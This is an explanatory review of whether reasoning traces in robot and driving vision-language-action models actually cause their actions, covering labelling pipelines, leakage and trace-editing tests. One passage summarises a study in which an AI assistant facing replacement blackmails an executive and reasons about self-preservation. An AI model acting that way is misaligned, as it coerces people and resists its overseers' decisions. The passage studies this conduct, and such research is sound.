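Whether reasoning traces can teach a policy to act on its reasoning depends partly on who wrote them. When people record demonstrations, such as steering a robot arm through a task or driving a car, they save the images and the motion but hardly ever their reasons. Another AI model usually adds the reasoning later. It receives the recording, often including what happened next, and writes down why the action made sense.

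In such data, the observation comes first, then the action, then a trace written by someone other than the driver. The policy has to write its trace before acting, so it learns to produce the kind of explanation that was originally written after the action was chosen. The explanation may well be right, since the reason for braking behind a stopped lorry is rarely in doubt, but nothing ensures that it matches what the driver was thinking.

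*STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2022) is a well-known version of this in language-model research. The researchers trained a model on its own written rationales when they ended in the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a rationale, and then trained it as if it had written that rationale without the hint. An arithmetic question determines its answer, so the model could in principle have worked out the answer without the hint. The practice is riskier for action models because a camera image often doesn't determine what a robot's operator did next.

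### How the main pipelines write reasons

Trinh and colleagues trace written reasoning in VLAs back to "embodied chain-of-thought", the method of Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The dataset held 60,000 demonstrations with more than 2.5 million time steps, too many for people to annotate. An automatic pipeline labelled them in seven days:

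1. A vision-language model describes the scene, and an object detector finds the objects.
2. A script takes the robot's recorded movement over the next four time steps and converts it into one of 729 stock phrases, such as "move left".
3. Other models locate the gripper in the image.
4. Gemini 1.0, a Google language model, receives the instruction, the scene description and the stock phrases. It writes a plan, assigns a sub-task to each step, and briefly explains each movement and sub-task.

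The parts of the finished trace come from different sources. The object positions come from the current image, but "move left" summarises the motion that the policy must predict next. Gemini's explanation is a guess based on a description of the scene and a list of what the arm did. Training on these traces raised the success rate of OpenVLA, an existing robot policy, by 28 percentage points on tasks that tested generalisation. The labels were therefore useful as a whole, but that result can't show whether the explanations contributed.

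Yin and colleagues produce the reasoning labels for DeepThinkVLA in two stages. First, a script picks out keyframes where the gripper opens or closes, because these often separate one sub-task from the next. A large cloud-hosted model then receives all the keyframes of an episode in order and, for each one, writes a short analysis of the scene and the next sub-task. The prompt requires each sub-task to match the change between the current image and the next one, but forbids any mention of other frames. The resulting text reads as if it were based only on the current image, although the model also had the later ones.

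In the second stage, Yin and colleagues fine-tune a smaller model on these labels and use it to label the frames in between. This produced 273,465 labelled frames from the LIBERO tasks. If the smaller model receives only the current image and the instruction, its labels can't contain information from the future, even though the labels it was trained on could.

Yin and colleagues also audited 1,000 labels from LIBERO and a second simulated benchmark. Every label mentioned a relevant object, and 99.9% contained a verb for a step of the task. A label that gives a false reason for grasping the right bowl would pass both checks, and the researchers acknowledge that the checks measure only the form of the text.

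NVIDIA paid more attention to timing. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier driving datasets for vague labels, for irrelevant reasons such as sunny weather, and for causes that appear only later in the video. One label it reprints explains that driving straight on "is likely due to the clear road ahead", wording that shows that the reason was a guess. NVIDIA calls the mistake of citing future events "causal confusion", a term De Haan and colleagues used for a policy that relies on the wrong input.

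NVIDIA calls its own labels "chain of causation". For a sudden event, the labelled moment is typically half a second before the car changes its behaviour. Human annotators watch the two seconds leading up to that moment and list whatever could matter, such as a traffic light or a pedestrian. They then watch the next six seconds and choose the driver's first decision from a fixed list that includes yielding and changing lanes. Finally, they write a trace that may cite only the factors already listed, plus any route or traffic rule that applies. A second annotator checks each label. One rule is to prefer the immediate cause, so the label for a car further back in the queue at a red light should say that it stopped for the car ahead, not for the light.

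Only about a tenth of the 700,000 video segments have human-verified labels. NVIDIA labelled the rest using models such as GPT-5. The labelling model receives the video, the car's path and a list of its manoeuvres. NVIDIA prompts it to take causes from the first two seconds and to use the later material to identify the decision. The labelling tool enforces that separation for people, but the model is only instructed to follow it. The model also discards causes it judges did not directly influence the decision, and it can see the decision when it makes that judgement.

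GPT-5 then graded a sample of 2,000 labels by answering true-or-false questions, and agreed with human graders 92% of the time. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. This is good evidence that the structured labels give more sensible reasons, but not that these were the driver's actual reasons. NVIDIA warns that a model can overfit to errors in the automatic labels.

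A later NVIDIA model, Alpamayo 2 Super, can write such labels. By default, it receives the car's recorded future path. For recordings without one, NVIDIA provides example code in which the model predicts a path and then labels it as though it were the observed motion. The model also writes a trace before choosing the path, but the code doesn't pass that trace to the labelling step. The new label therefore replaces the original trace and explains a path that nobody drove. For developers who want checked text, NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) announced manually verified labels for part of its open driving dataset.

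The newest of these pipelines is ARC-Trace (October 2026), which Puthumanaillam and colleagues applied to DROID, a large collection of real-robot demonstrations. They labelled about 75,000 of its 95,658 episodes, producing 1.2 million labelled frames. Gemini 2.5 Pro first receives the whole video from the robot's wrist camera, writes a detailed narrative and selects keyframes. GPT-5.5 then generates checks on the state of the scene, such as whether the gripper is open. Finally, GPT-5.5 takes each keyframe in turn and describes the current state, why it matters, what effect to aim for, what to do and avoid, and whether the task is complete.

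GPT-5.5 hasn't yet received the future keyframes, and its prompt includes an instruction not to infer anything from them. But each request includes Gemini's note on why the frame matters, which may reveal some of what happens later because Gemini wrote it with the whole video available. The pipeline description also lists the full narrative among GPT-5.5's inputs, though the printed prompt doesn't include it. If GPT-5.5 did receive the narrative, it had an account of everything the robot did later.

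Puthumanaillam and colleagues argue that a successful demonstration already contains the information needed to recover the reasoning. It plausibly contains enough to find a good reason for the movement, but it doesn't contain enough to identify the operator's own reason when several reasons would have led to the same movement.

### Leakage: two ways to pick up a mug

If a labeller can see the action, the label can contain information about the action that the observation lacks. This is called *leakage*. Suppose a robot can lift a mug equally well by the handle or the rim. The operator uses each grasp half the time, and nothing in the image or instruction predicts which. A labeller watches the recording and writes "grasp the handle" or "grasp the rim" to match.

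In the recordings, P(handle | label = "handle") is 100%. But changing the label afterwards could not have changed what the operator did, so P(handle | do(label = "handle")) is still 50%. Imitation teaches the policy the first relationship, but the policy writes the text before it acts. Its text can therefore come to cause its actions, even though the labels did not cause the operator's.

When two grasps are equally good, as in the earlier fork-in-the-road example, this is harmless and even helpful, because an operator can read the policy's choice in advance or change it. But the stated reason can be wrong. If the labeller adds "because the handle faces the arm", and the handle also faced the arm when the operator chose the rim, the handle's direction can't be what decided the grasp. The policy may come to depend on the word "handle" while the explanation around it has no effect.

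Leakage becomes a problem when the choice matters and the policy lacks the information to make it. Suppose the operator has filled half the mugs, and a full mug spills unless the robot takes it by the handle. The operator knows which mugs are full and takes those by the handle and the empty ones by the rim, but the camera can't see inside. A labeller who sees liquid later in the video writes "the mug is full, so grasp the handle". The table compares a policy trained on these labels with one trained on the actions alone, assuming both learn the recorded frequencies exactly and sample from them.

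| | Actions only | With leaked labels |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for writing the trace | none | 0.69 nats |
| Loss for the action, given the recorded trace | 0.69 nats | 0 |
| Total loss | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Matches the operator's grasp when given the recorded trace | 50% | 100% |
| Matches the operator's grasp when deployed | 50% | 50% |

With these labels, the policy guesses in the trace instead of in the action, and the guess is no more accurate. The policy scores perfectly on a test that supplies recorded traces, but in use it must write the trace itself without knowing whether the mug is full. It then acts on its guess and spills half of the full mugs. The policy without traces does no better, but it doesn't give its operator a false report that an empty mug is full.

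If the handle also works for empty mugs, a robot that can't see inside does best by using the handle every time. Neither policy learns this, because both imitate an operator who had more information.

When leakage makes a label cite something outside the observation, it also trains the policy to mention such things without evidence. *Alpamayo-R1* lists invented causes among the weaknesses of its imitation stage, but attributes them to weak grounding in the image and does not single out leaked labels.

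At deployment, ARC-Trace uses a separate vision-language model to write the traces from the current images and the instruction, because the robot models' own language components were less reliable at generating traces than at using them. Leakage could contribute to this difference, but so could the limited ability of small language components.

### When the demonstrator's own reasoning is available

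If the demonstrator is a computer program, developers can record its reasons as it acts. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) used a scripted bot that solves tasks in a simulated grid world of rooms, doors and keys. The bot keeps track of its sub-goals, which determine its moves. Hu and Clune translated the sub-goals into English and trained a network on a million demonstrations. One part of the network writes a thought, and another chooses an action based on that thought and the observation.

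These labels describe actual causes of the recorded actions. An agent trained on them learned faster than one that imitated actions alone. Halting the agent whenever it wrote that it would take a forbidden action prevented almost all such actions. Its written thoughts therefore predicted its actions well, but M2's by-product traces would do that too, and this agent could also have acted from the observation alone.

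Search algorithms are an even cleaner case, because the answer follows from the recorded steps. A* search finds a shortest path through a maze by repeatedly exploring from the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 50,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. One model learned to output only the path, and another to write the A* search log before the path. For a third, they swapped the logs between mazes, so each correct path in its training data followed a well-formed log of a different maze.

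The path-only model solved a few per cent of new mazes. The model trained on genuine logs and the one trained on swapped logs each solved about half. On some mazes generated by other methods, the model trained on swapped logs did better. The model trained on genuine logs also sometimes produced a correct path after writing an invalid log.

The swapped logs can't have helped by describing the maze, because they described the wrong one. Training on traces can therefore improve performance even when their meaning is irrelevant. The model trained on genuine logs may still have used their meaning, and testing that would require editing its logs. The models also had no language pretraining, whereas a driving model with such pretraining would have some understanding of "brake" before it sees any labels. Still, given this result, we can't assume that a model will use labels as intended just because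 they are correct and come from the real decision process.

### Checks before training

The first step is to find out who or what wrote each part of the trace. A single embodied chain-of-thought label combines the output of an object detector, a script and a language model, and only some of these parts depend on the recorded movement. Text that the demonstrator produced before acting may describe a cause of the action, whereas even accurate text from another source is only an explanation of it.

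A builder should then compare everything the labeller could see with what the policy will receive. The exact prompt is better evidence than a summary of the pipeline, as the discrepancy in ARC-Trace shows. Differences in viewpoint matter as well as differences in time. NVIDIA's annotators have a view from above with boxes around obstacles, whereas Alpamayo-R1 uses two forward cameras, so an annotator could cite a car that neither camera shows. The labeller can also have less information than the policy. In one ARC-Trace example, GPT-5.5 received only the wrist-camera image, so it wrote that the pot wasn't visible, although the policy also has an outside view.

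To check that the stated cause came before the action, a builder can cut the recording at the moment the policy must act and have someone who hasn't seen the rest look for the cause. NVIDIA's rule for stopping at traffic lights has a similar safeguard. It places the labelled moment half a second before braking or at the frame where the light changes, whichever is later. Without the second condition, if a driver slowed early, the label could give the light as the cause while it was still green.

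A possible cause that came before an action may still not be the reason for it. Recordings in which the same possible cause was present but the operator acted differently can help check this, as with the mug handle that faced the arm in both cases.

The last check is whether the label helps predict the action once the observation is known. The earlier comparison of two action predictors, one with recorded traces and one without, measures this but can't separate leakage from useful reasoning. To separate them, the builder trains and tests a third predictor on new labels for the same recordings, written by a labeller who receives only what the policy will receive. In the example of the full mugs, the loss would be 0.69 nats without labels, zero with the original labels and 0.69 with the new ones, so the entire gain would have come from leakage. If the new labels do reduce the loss, they contain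 something useful that the policy could learn to write for itself.

All three predictors need the instruction as well as the image. *LIBERO-Goal*, one of the four LIBERO suites that Trinh and colleagues compare, has ten tasks in the same scene, so the image alone can't identify the goal. If a predictor had only the image, a trace that mentions the stove would greatly improve its predictions, even if the trace only repeated the instruction to turn the stove on.

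## Testing by editing the reasoning

The most direct way to test whether a trained model's traces affect its actions is to change a trace and see what the model does. This is the trace substitution introduced earlier with the braking car. With a real model, the result can be misleading. The action may change only because the new text is longer or oddly worded, or it may stay the same because the instruction already supplies what the trace would have added. Much of the work in these tests is ruling out such explanations.

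### Cutting traces short and planting mistakes

The method comes from research on language models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight multiple-choice tests and altered its traces in four ways. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately. They had a second model insert a mistake in one sentence and let the first model continue from there. In the other two alterations, they either replaced the whole trace with rows of dots or had a model reword the trace.

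Having the complete trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dots did not improve accuracy, and reworded traces worked about as well as the originals. How much the answers depended on the trace had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing a trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model depended on its traces more there than on any other task except algebra. A trace can therefore change individual answers while barely changing average accuracy. This matters for robots because testers often measure only task success.

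*LIFT* (2025) measures truncation more finely, as a fall in the log-probability of the answer:

effect of step i and everything after it = log P(answer | question, whole trace) − log P(answer | question, steps before i)

Truncation has the advantage of adding no text. A sentence planted to introduce a mistake may be unnatural or clash with the sentences around it, and the model may respond to that instead of to the mistake.

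But truncation shows only whether the model still needs the rest of its trace, not whether it would respond to different text there. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a language-model agent that moves through a grid drawn in text, picks up a key and opens a door. They interrupted its traces at many points and forced it to choose a move. In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through, so for about half of the decisions, cutting off the second half of the trace would not have changed the move.

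Text in that second half could still change the move. Okcu and colleagues appended a sentence asserting that the agent's second choice was correct. That move became its first choice every time the agent had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the first choice in only 9.6% of cases. They also transplanted the opening of a trace from one position on the grid into another. The agent then gave the move from the transplanted trace a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move 0.13 to 0.17.

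### How to run the test

For an action model, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a claim that should affect the action, and write down in advance what a model that used it would do. "A pedestrian is in the lane" should shorten a car's planned path. "The weather is clear" predicts nothing in particular, so it makes a poor test.
2. Write the substitute in the model's usual format and at its usual length, and change everything in the trace that follows from the claim. If a tester deletes the pedestrian but leaves "so slow down" in place, a model that uses only the last sentence will look unresponsive.
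3. Hold everything else fixed, including the images, the instruction, the recent motion and any random numbers the decoder uses. The substitute also has to reach the part of the network that acts. Alpamayo's path decoder uses stored representations of the trace, so Nguyen and colleagues run the network over the new text to rebuild them.
4. Run the same procedure with control texts.
5. Measure how far the action moves and in which direction.
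6. Repeat the test in closed loop, inserting the substitute every time the model would write a new trace. After a single edit, the model would simply write a fresh trace at the next step.

The quantity in step 5 is a difference between two averages:

effect = mean action with the substitute − mean action with the model's own trace

For a car, the action might be the number of metres it plans to travel in the next two seconds. The reasoning is causally valid for this claim only if the edit changes the action in the direction predicted in step 1. A tester should calculate uncertainty from the number of independent runs or tasks, not time steps, because neighbouring moments of one drive are nearly the same. Trinh and colleagues ran 600 robot episodes in each condition but treated the ten tasks as their sample.

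Step 6 can change the conclusion. In open loop, a trace calling for acceleration lengthened ORION's planned path by 0.17 metres. When the car followed the paths planned this way, it drove slightly slower than normal, at 6.35 metres per second instead of 6.45.

### What each control rules out

| Control text | What it preserves | What a change in the action suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace, reinserted | Everything | The editing procedure itself disturbs the model |
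| The same words, shuffled | Vocabulary and length | The model responds to something other than the sentences |
| Gibberish, or one word repeated | Length, at most | Almost any text in that position affects the model |
| No trace | Nothing | The model uses the text somehow, or its absence disrupts the model |

The first and easiest of these checks is to reinsert the model's own trace. When Nguyen and colleagues did this with the Alpamayo models, the planned paths did not change at all. ORION's paths differed by less than two millimetres.

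Trinh and colleagues' procedure for DeepThinkVLA is less clean because it feeds the trace back with a duplicate set of its opening and closing markers. At the one state they checked, this changed the first arm movement by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that movement's largest translation component. They didn't measure how the duplication affects task success, so it may have changed the size of their effects. The extra markers can't have directed the robot to a particular object, since they carry no information about which one to pick up.

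Shuffling destroys the sentences but keeps words such as "pedestrian" and "stop". If shuffled text works as well as the original, the model might still be responding to the meaning of a keyword. To rule that out, a tester needs substitute traces that call for opposite actions. Removing the trace is also an imperfect control, because a model that always had one during training may act badly without it simply because the input is unfamiliar. If the model acts just as well without a trace, it doesn't need one for that task, though a wrong trace might still mislead it.

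### Text the model would not have written

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to demonstrate a more general problem with hand-written substitutes. The paper calls an edit "off-policy" if the model would not plausibly have written it at that point. The model may ignore such a sentence or correct it a few lines later, in which case the test will understate how much the model's reasoning matters.

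Macar and colleagues' main scenario gives an AI assistant that is about to be replaced an opportunity to blackmail an executive. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and other possible deterrents into the model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces mostly had little effect on the blackmail rate. The researchers then had the model rewrite the sentence many times from the same starting point and kept the versions that expressed the intended meaning. These resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. In the text near the insertion, the researchers found no visible response to 24.5% of the hand-written sentences, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones.

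They also found that a model may restate a removed idea, so they resampled until the idea stayed out of the trace and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Statements of a plan were harder to remove, and removing them affected the decision more. The method takes a lot of computing because it uses 100 continuations for each sentence.

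For action models, resampling also can't supply the conflicting pairs of scene and trace that separate M1, which acts on its trace, from M2, which acts on the image. On an empty road, a driving model will hardly ever write that a pedestrian is in the way, however many times it is sampled. As a compromise, testers can use text that the model wrote in another situation, so that the wording is at least its own. Trinh and colleagues give DeepThinkVLA the correct instruction and the current image, then insert the trace it writes into a run with a garbled instruction. Macar and colleagues would still call this off-policy.

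The objection weakens null results more than positive ones. If unnatural text usually has too little influence, a large effect in the stated direction is still good evidence. A large effect in any other direction may be an artefact of the text, as the tests of ORION show.

### Two driving models that respond differently

In VLADriveBench, Nguyen and colleagues first scored how well the traces of ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 matched the models' driving. Each scenario had one thing to respond to, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. Three language models labelled the action each trace called for, and their majority labels agreed almost perfectly with a human's on 200 samples. The researchers then compared these labels with the planned change in speed. They gave credit if an ambiguous phrase could fit the planned change, so "maintain speed" from a near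 standstill counted as a call to accelerate. They also weighted each metre of road equally so a long wait at a red light would not dominate the score.

The table shows the agreement within ten metres of the target.

| Scenario | ORION | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 79% | 100% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 92% | 47% |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 98% | 52% |
| Red light | 77% | 96% |
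| Green light | 88% | 50% |
| Stop sign | 76% | 95% |

ORION's agreement between trace and action is higher on average than Alpamayo's and much more even. The gap was wider between ten and twenty metres from a stopped car blocking the lane, where agreement was 92% for ORION and 13% for Alpamayo. This is partly because Alpamayo slows early and is already crawling well before it reaches the obstacle, while its trace still calls for deceleration. At two to four metres per second, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to hold its speed in all but one of 2,125 stretches of road, whatever its trace called for.

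But ORION's traces were less accurate. When a pedestrian stood or walked in its lane more than 20 metres away, 72% of its traces mentioned something that wasn't there, compared with 19% for Alpamayo 1.5. In a manual check of 126 ORION traces, 14.3% contained contradictions. For the Alpamayo models the figure was below 0.2%.

The researchers then edited the traces. For ORION, they took a trace it had written when it braked and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty city street. This shortened the path planned for the next three seconds by an average of 0.437 metres. The same trace with its words shuffled shortened the path by 0.429 metres. Replacing the whole text with repetitions of "depicts", a word that appears in all of ORION's traces on that street, shortened it by 0.846 metres. Averages over nine random seeds were slightly smaller but had the same pattern.

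The original trace mentioned a stationary car 30 metres ahead, but its decision was to maintain speed and follow the lane, not to brake. So the trace's effect already conflicted with its stated decision before the researchers shuffled the words. When they changed parts of the trace separately, the bland opening description of the street often mattered more than the listed objects or the decision.

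Traces that did call for braking made the car go faster. The researchers wrote texts in which a pedestrian, an animal or a red light required the car to slow down and stop. With any of these inserted, ORION drove at about 8.2 metres per second, compared with 6.45 normally. It drove just as fast when each of the trace's three answers contained only the word "depicts" three times, but slowed to 3.5 metres per second when each contained the word 150 times. ORION therefore seems to respond partly to length, and the braking texts were shorter than the trace that slowed the car. A tester who had tried only the first trace and measured only whether the car slowed down would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

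Alpamayo 1.5's planned path changed in the direction its edited trace called for. On the same empty street, the path for the next two seconds became 0.391 metres shorter when the trace called for stopping for a car, 0.346 metres shorter when it called for stopping for a pedestrian, and 0.083 metres longer when it called for accelerating. Results on a second street were similar. In closed loop, the edit about stopping for a car left the vehicle 2.1 metres behind its normal position after two seconds, 10.2 metres after four, and 20.1 metres after 5.9 (95% interval 17.1 to 23.0). The edit about accelerating had no detectable effect in closed loop, possibly because the vehicle was already travelling at its normal speed.

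This is strong evidence that the content of Alpamayo 1.5's trace affects its driving, but it doesn't show how much of a sentence the model uses. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test shuffled versions of the Alpamayo texts, so the model could be responding to the words "stop" and "accelerate" and ignoring the reasons.

Alpamayo-R1 responded in the same directions but more weakly. The inserted car shortened its planned path by only 0.066 metres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning in version 1.5, which was meant to make the text and the driving agree. But version 1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these three changes.

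### With a real obstacle in view

Inserting a false obstacle into the trace when the road is empty measures the indirect effect through the trace. The reverse test puts a real obstacle on the road and inserts a trace that calls for acceleration because the road is supposedly clear. In the earlier-described tests of this kind, the false text made Alpamayo 1.5 hit pedestrians in seven of eight runs, but it never made the model hit a car that filled the lane.

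Four runs for each position are too few to show whether it matters if the pedestrian stands near the kerb or in the middle of the lane. The difference between the pedestrian and the stopped car is clearer. Alpamayo 1.5 slows down on an empty road when the trace is edited to mention a stopped car, but when a stopped car is really there, editing the trace to say the road is clear has no effect. This resembles the policy that brakes if either the image or the trace indicates an obstacle. With a pedestrian, the model is closer to M1 and follows the text. A tester who used only one obstacle, or only one of the two tests, could have concluded that the trace controlled the driving or that it had no effect.

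Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to how prominent the obstacle is in the camera image, and they expect its size, distance and contrast all to matter. As with the 20.1-metre result, the image would probably have more influence with real video.

### One robot policy, two results

Two studies of the robot policy DeepThinkVLA appear to contradict each other. Trinh and colleagues used LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene. As described earlier, they garbled the instruction by renaming its objects. They also renamed every object in the trace.

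| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Garbled | Written from the garbled instruction | 11.5% |
| Garbled | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows give the 47.8-point gain reported earlier (95% interval 31.7 to 63.8). All ten tasks improved, by between 10.0 and 86.7 points. The remaining shortfall of 38.0 points may be due to the wrong instruction, the conflict between two texts, or the editing procedure.

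*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the instruction correct and changed only the trace, using the same 100 episodes for each replacement. Four of the replacements each reversed one kind of claim and left the rest of the text unchanged. For example, "is now holding" became "is now not holding", and "grasp" became "release".

| Trace | Success | Change, with 95% interval |
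|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% | – |
| Correct | 89% | +3 (−2 to 8) |
| Grasp state reversed | 87% | +1 (−4 to 6) |
| Object identity changed | 87% | +1 (−5 to 7) |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% | +2 (−3 to 8) |
| Chosen action reversed | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) |
| Gibberish | 90% | +4 (−1 to 9) |
| None | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) |

The policy completed its tasks no more often with a correct trace than with gibberish or no trace. The edits did affect its movements. Gripper commands differed from those in the original run in 18.6% to 26.7% of the edited stretches. But reversing "grasp" and "release" changed them in only 18.8%, about as often as removing the trace (18.6%) and less often than gibberish (22.2%). These figures come from comparing whole runs, which gradually diverge, so they include differences in timing as well as direct responses to the text.

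### Why the two studies differ

The two tests differ most in where else the robot could get its goal. In Trinh and colleagues' test, the instruction named the wrong object and the scene suited all ten tasks, so only the inserted trace identified the right goal. In Karnik and colleagues' test, the correct instruction was always present. A policy that uses whichever source is available would produce both results.

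Even in the first test, the trace may not have been the only clue to the task. Garbling changed the objects but not the verbs, and only one of the ten tasks involves turning something on, so "turn on the cream cheese box" still suggests the stove. The correct trace raised success by an average of 66 points on the four tasks that begin with "turn on", "push" or "open", and by 36 points on the six that begin with "put". Some of the gain on the first four may therefore have come from removing a misleading trace, after which the verb was enough to identify the task. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that their test both removes a wrong trace and supplies a right one, and that pairing the garbled instruction with an empty trace would separate the two effects.

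The fairer comparison is with their second row, where the instruction was correct and renaming objects in the trace still lowered performance by 20.8 points. The size of the drop depends on the benchmark. In earlier runs on all four LIBERO suites, the same edit lowered performance by 19.3 points on Goal but only 6.2 on Spatial, 4.7 on Long and 3.2 on Object. In those last three suites, a model can infer most of the task from the scene. LIBERO-Object, for instance, has ten scenes with one task each.

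Other robot policies show the same pattern. In one test, *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A version of π0 still succeeded on 96.2% of Object episodes, 79.0% of Spatial and 69.4% of Long, but only 5.4% of Goal. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a harder version of the benchmark, the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 53.2% of Goal episodes and between 80.5% and 99.0% on the other suites when the instructions were changed.

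About a quarter of the episodes in Karnik and colleagues' main evaluation, which used LIBERO-Plus, were Goal tasks. If their 100 substitution episodes had the same mix, the expected average loss from renaming objects would be about 8.5 points, based on Trinh and colleagues' figures. That is much less than 20.8, but still just outside the interval of −5 to 7 for changed object identity. The mix of tasks therefore explains most of the gap, though perhaps not all.

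The edits also differ. Trinh and colleagues rename every object consistently, which did the most damage of the six kinds of corruption they compare on all four suites. A wrong name gives the policy something to follow in place of the instruction, while gibberish names no object. In five recorded episodes of the stove task, the robot succeeded when the false name referred to something absent from the scene, such as a basket. It failed both times the name referred to the cream cheese, which was on the table. Five episodes of one task can only suggest a pattern, but that pattern would explain why a plausible error can do harm when gibberish does not.

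Finally, 100 episodes are too few to detect a small effect. Karnik and colleagues put the limit at roughly ten points in either direction. Yin and colleagues ran the finished DeepThinkVLA with and without traces under the altered movements described earlier. The alteration lowered its success rate by 24.4 points with traces and 27.7 points without them. The later study by Karnik and colleagues could not have detected a benefit of 3.3 points.

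### Intentions stated early

Karnik and colleagues also compared the policy's traces with its gripper's movements. About 81% of the traces stated an intention to grasp or release something. Over the next ten simulation steps, the fingers moved more than two millimetres in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%. In the remaining 76.1%, they moved less than that or not at all.

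Timing may explain much of this missing motion. The model writes a new trace every ten steps. If the arm needs 60 steps to reach a bowl, the model may write "grasp the bowl" six times before the fingers close. A policy that carried out every intention would then score only 17%, because five of the six traces came early. A trace that repeats "grasp" after the gripper has closed would also count as having no effect.

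The training labels may add to this. Yin and colleagues' keyframes fall where the gripper opens or closes, which is often the boundary between two sub-tasks. If the label for the moment when the fingers close on a bowl already describes putting it down, a model trained on it could write about placing the bowl while the fingers are still closing. If Karnik and colleagues' keywords for release cover such phrases, this would help explain why stated releases had the worst results, with opposite motion in 23.7% of cases and matching motion in 8.7%. It would be fairer to count an intention as fulfilled if the gripper moved the right way before the trace switched to another sub-task.

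The words "grasp" and "release" in the reasoning do not control the gripper. When the researchers swapped them wherever they appeared, the robot still completed 91% of its tasks. A policy that took its gripper commands from those words, early or late, would have failed far more often.

### Correcting traces as the model writes them

Reversed claims are open to Macar and colleagues' objection, since the model would rarely write them. Karnik and colleagues have a second test that largely avoids it. Their method, TRUST, uses a separate network that receives the camera images and the unfinished trace and estimates the probability that the finished trace will be correct. When the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST takes the model's ten most likely next tokens and shifts their probabilities:

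new P(token) ∝ model's P(token) × exp(β × (score of token − average score))

The score is the predicted log-odds that the trace will be correct if the model writes that token next, and β sets how strong the correction is. The action model doesn't change, and every word is one it was already likely to write.

On DeepThinkVLA, the corrections raised the share of correct claims about what the gripper was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, as judged by another AI model. Correct claims about what to do next rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. Task success over 1,509 episodes barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. So the null result doesn't depend on the text being unnatural, at least when the instruction is correct. The rate at which gripper motion matched the text rose from 9.0% to 14.0%. This doesn't show that the gripper followed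 the text, because more accurate traces would match the motion better even if they didn't cause it.

Correcting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning traces changed how it drove. In one example, the model approached a yellow left-turn arrow, but its trace gave the green light for traffic going straight as the reason to accelerate. With a corrected trace, the model slowed for the arrow, and the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of its six sampled paths fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02 metres.

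Karnik and colleagues then ran TRUST on 888 simulated driving clips. The share of correct traces, measured on a separate set, rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On the 300 hardest clips, collisions fell from 15.33% to 10.67%. Statements about braking more than doubled, from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total loss of speed after them nearly tripled, so braking after each statement was, on average, no weaker than before.

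The collision result needs some caution because the researchers defined the hard clips as those on which the uncorrected model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. Some of those runs may have gone badly by chance, and these would tend to improve on a second attempt with or without TRUST. As a partial check, a comparison method wrote four complete traces and used the best one. It reduced path errors on the same clips but left collisions at 15.33%, so selection alone probably doesn't explain the fall in collisions. Across all 888 clips, however, collisions fell only from 16.22% to 15.32%, which was not statistically significant. These rates imply 14 fewer collisions on the hard clips and about six more on the other 588.

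## Testing by changing the scene and comparing words with actions

Trace substitution works only if a tester can interrupt the model between writing and acting. Two other kinds of test use only the model's ordinary inputs and outputs. A tester can compare the trace with the scene and with the action that followed, or change the scene and see whether the trace and action both respond. These tests are practical to run on thousands of scenes and they find real faults, but they don't isolate the effect of the text. For language models, *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it takes the same position as the answer and intervening on the reasoning changes the answer.

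### Matching traces to scenes and paths

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded scenes, changing only the random seed. They compared the 300 traces with the scenes and the planned paths. They used a keyword search to find the road users and manoeuvres mentioned in each trace, the dataset's automatic obstacle labels to identify the road users present, and thresholds on speed and sideways movement to identify the manoeuvres in each path.

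Their main result is an "overall reasoning fidelity" of 42.5%, the average of a 35.3% score for road users and a 49.6% score for manoeuvres. It is not the share of traces that were true. The score for road users falls whenever a trace leaves one out, because it divides the number of road users in both the trace and the scene by the number in either. If a trace correctly mentions only the car ahead, but the labels also list a pedestrian on the pavement and a car in the next lane, the trace scores one third, although everything in it is true.

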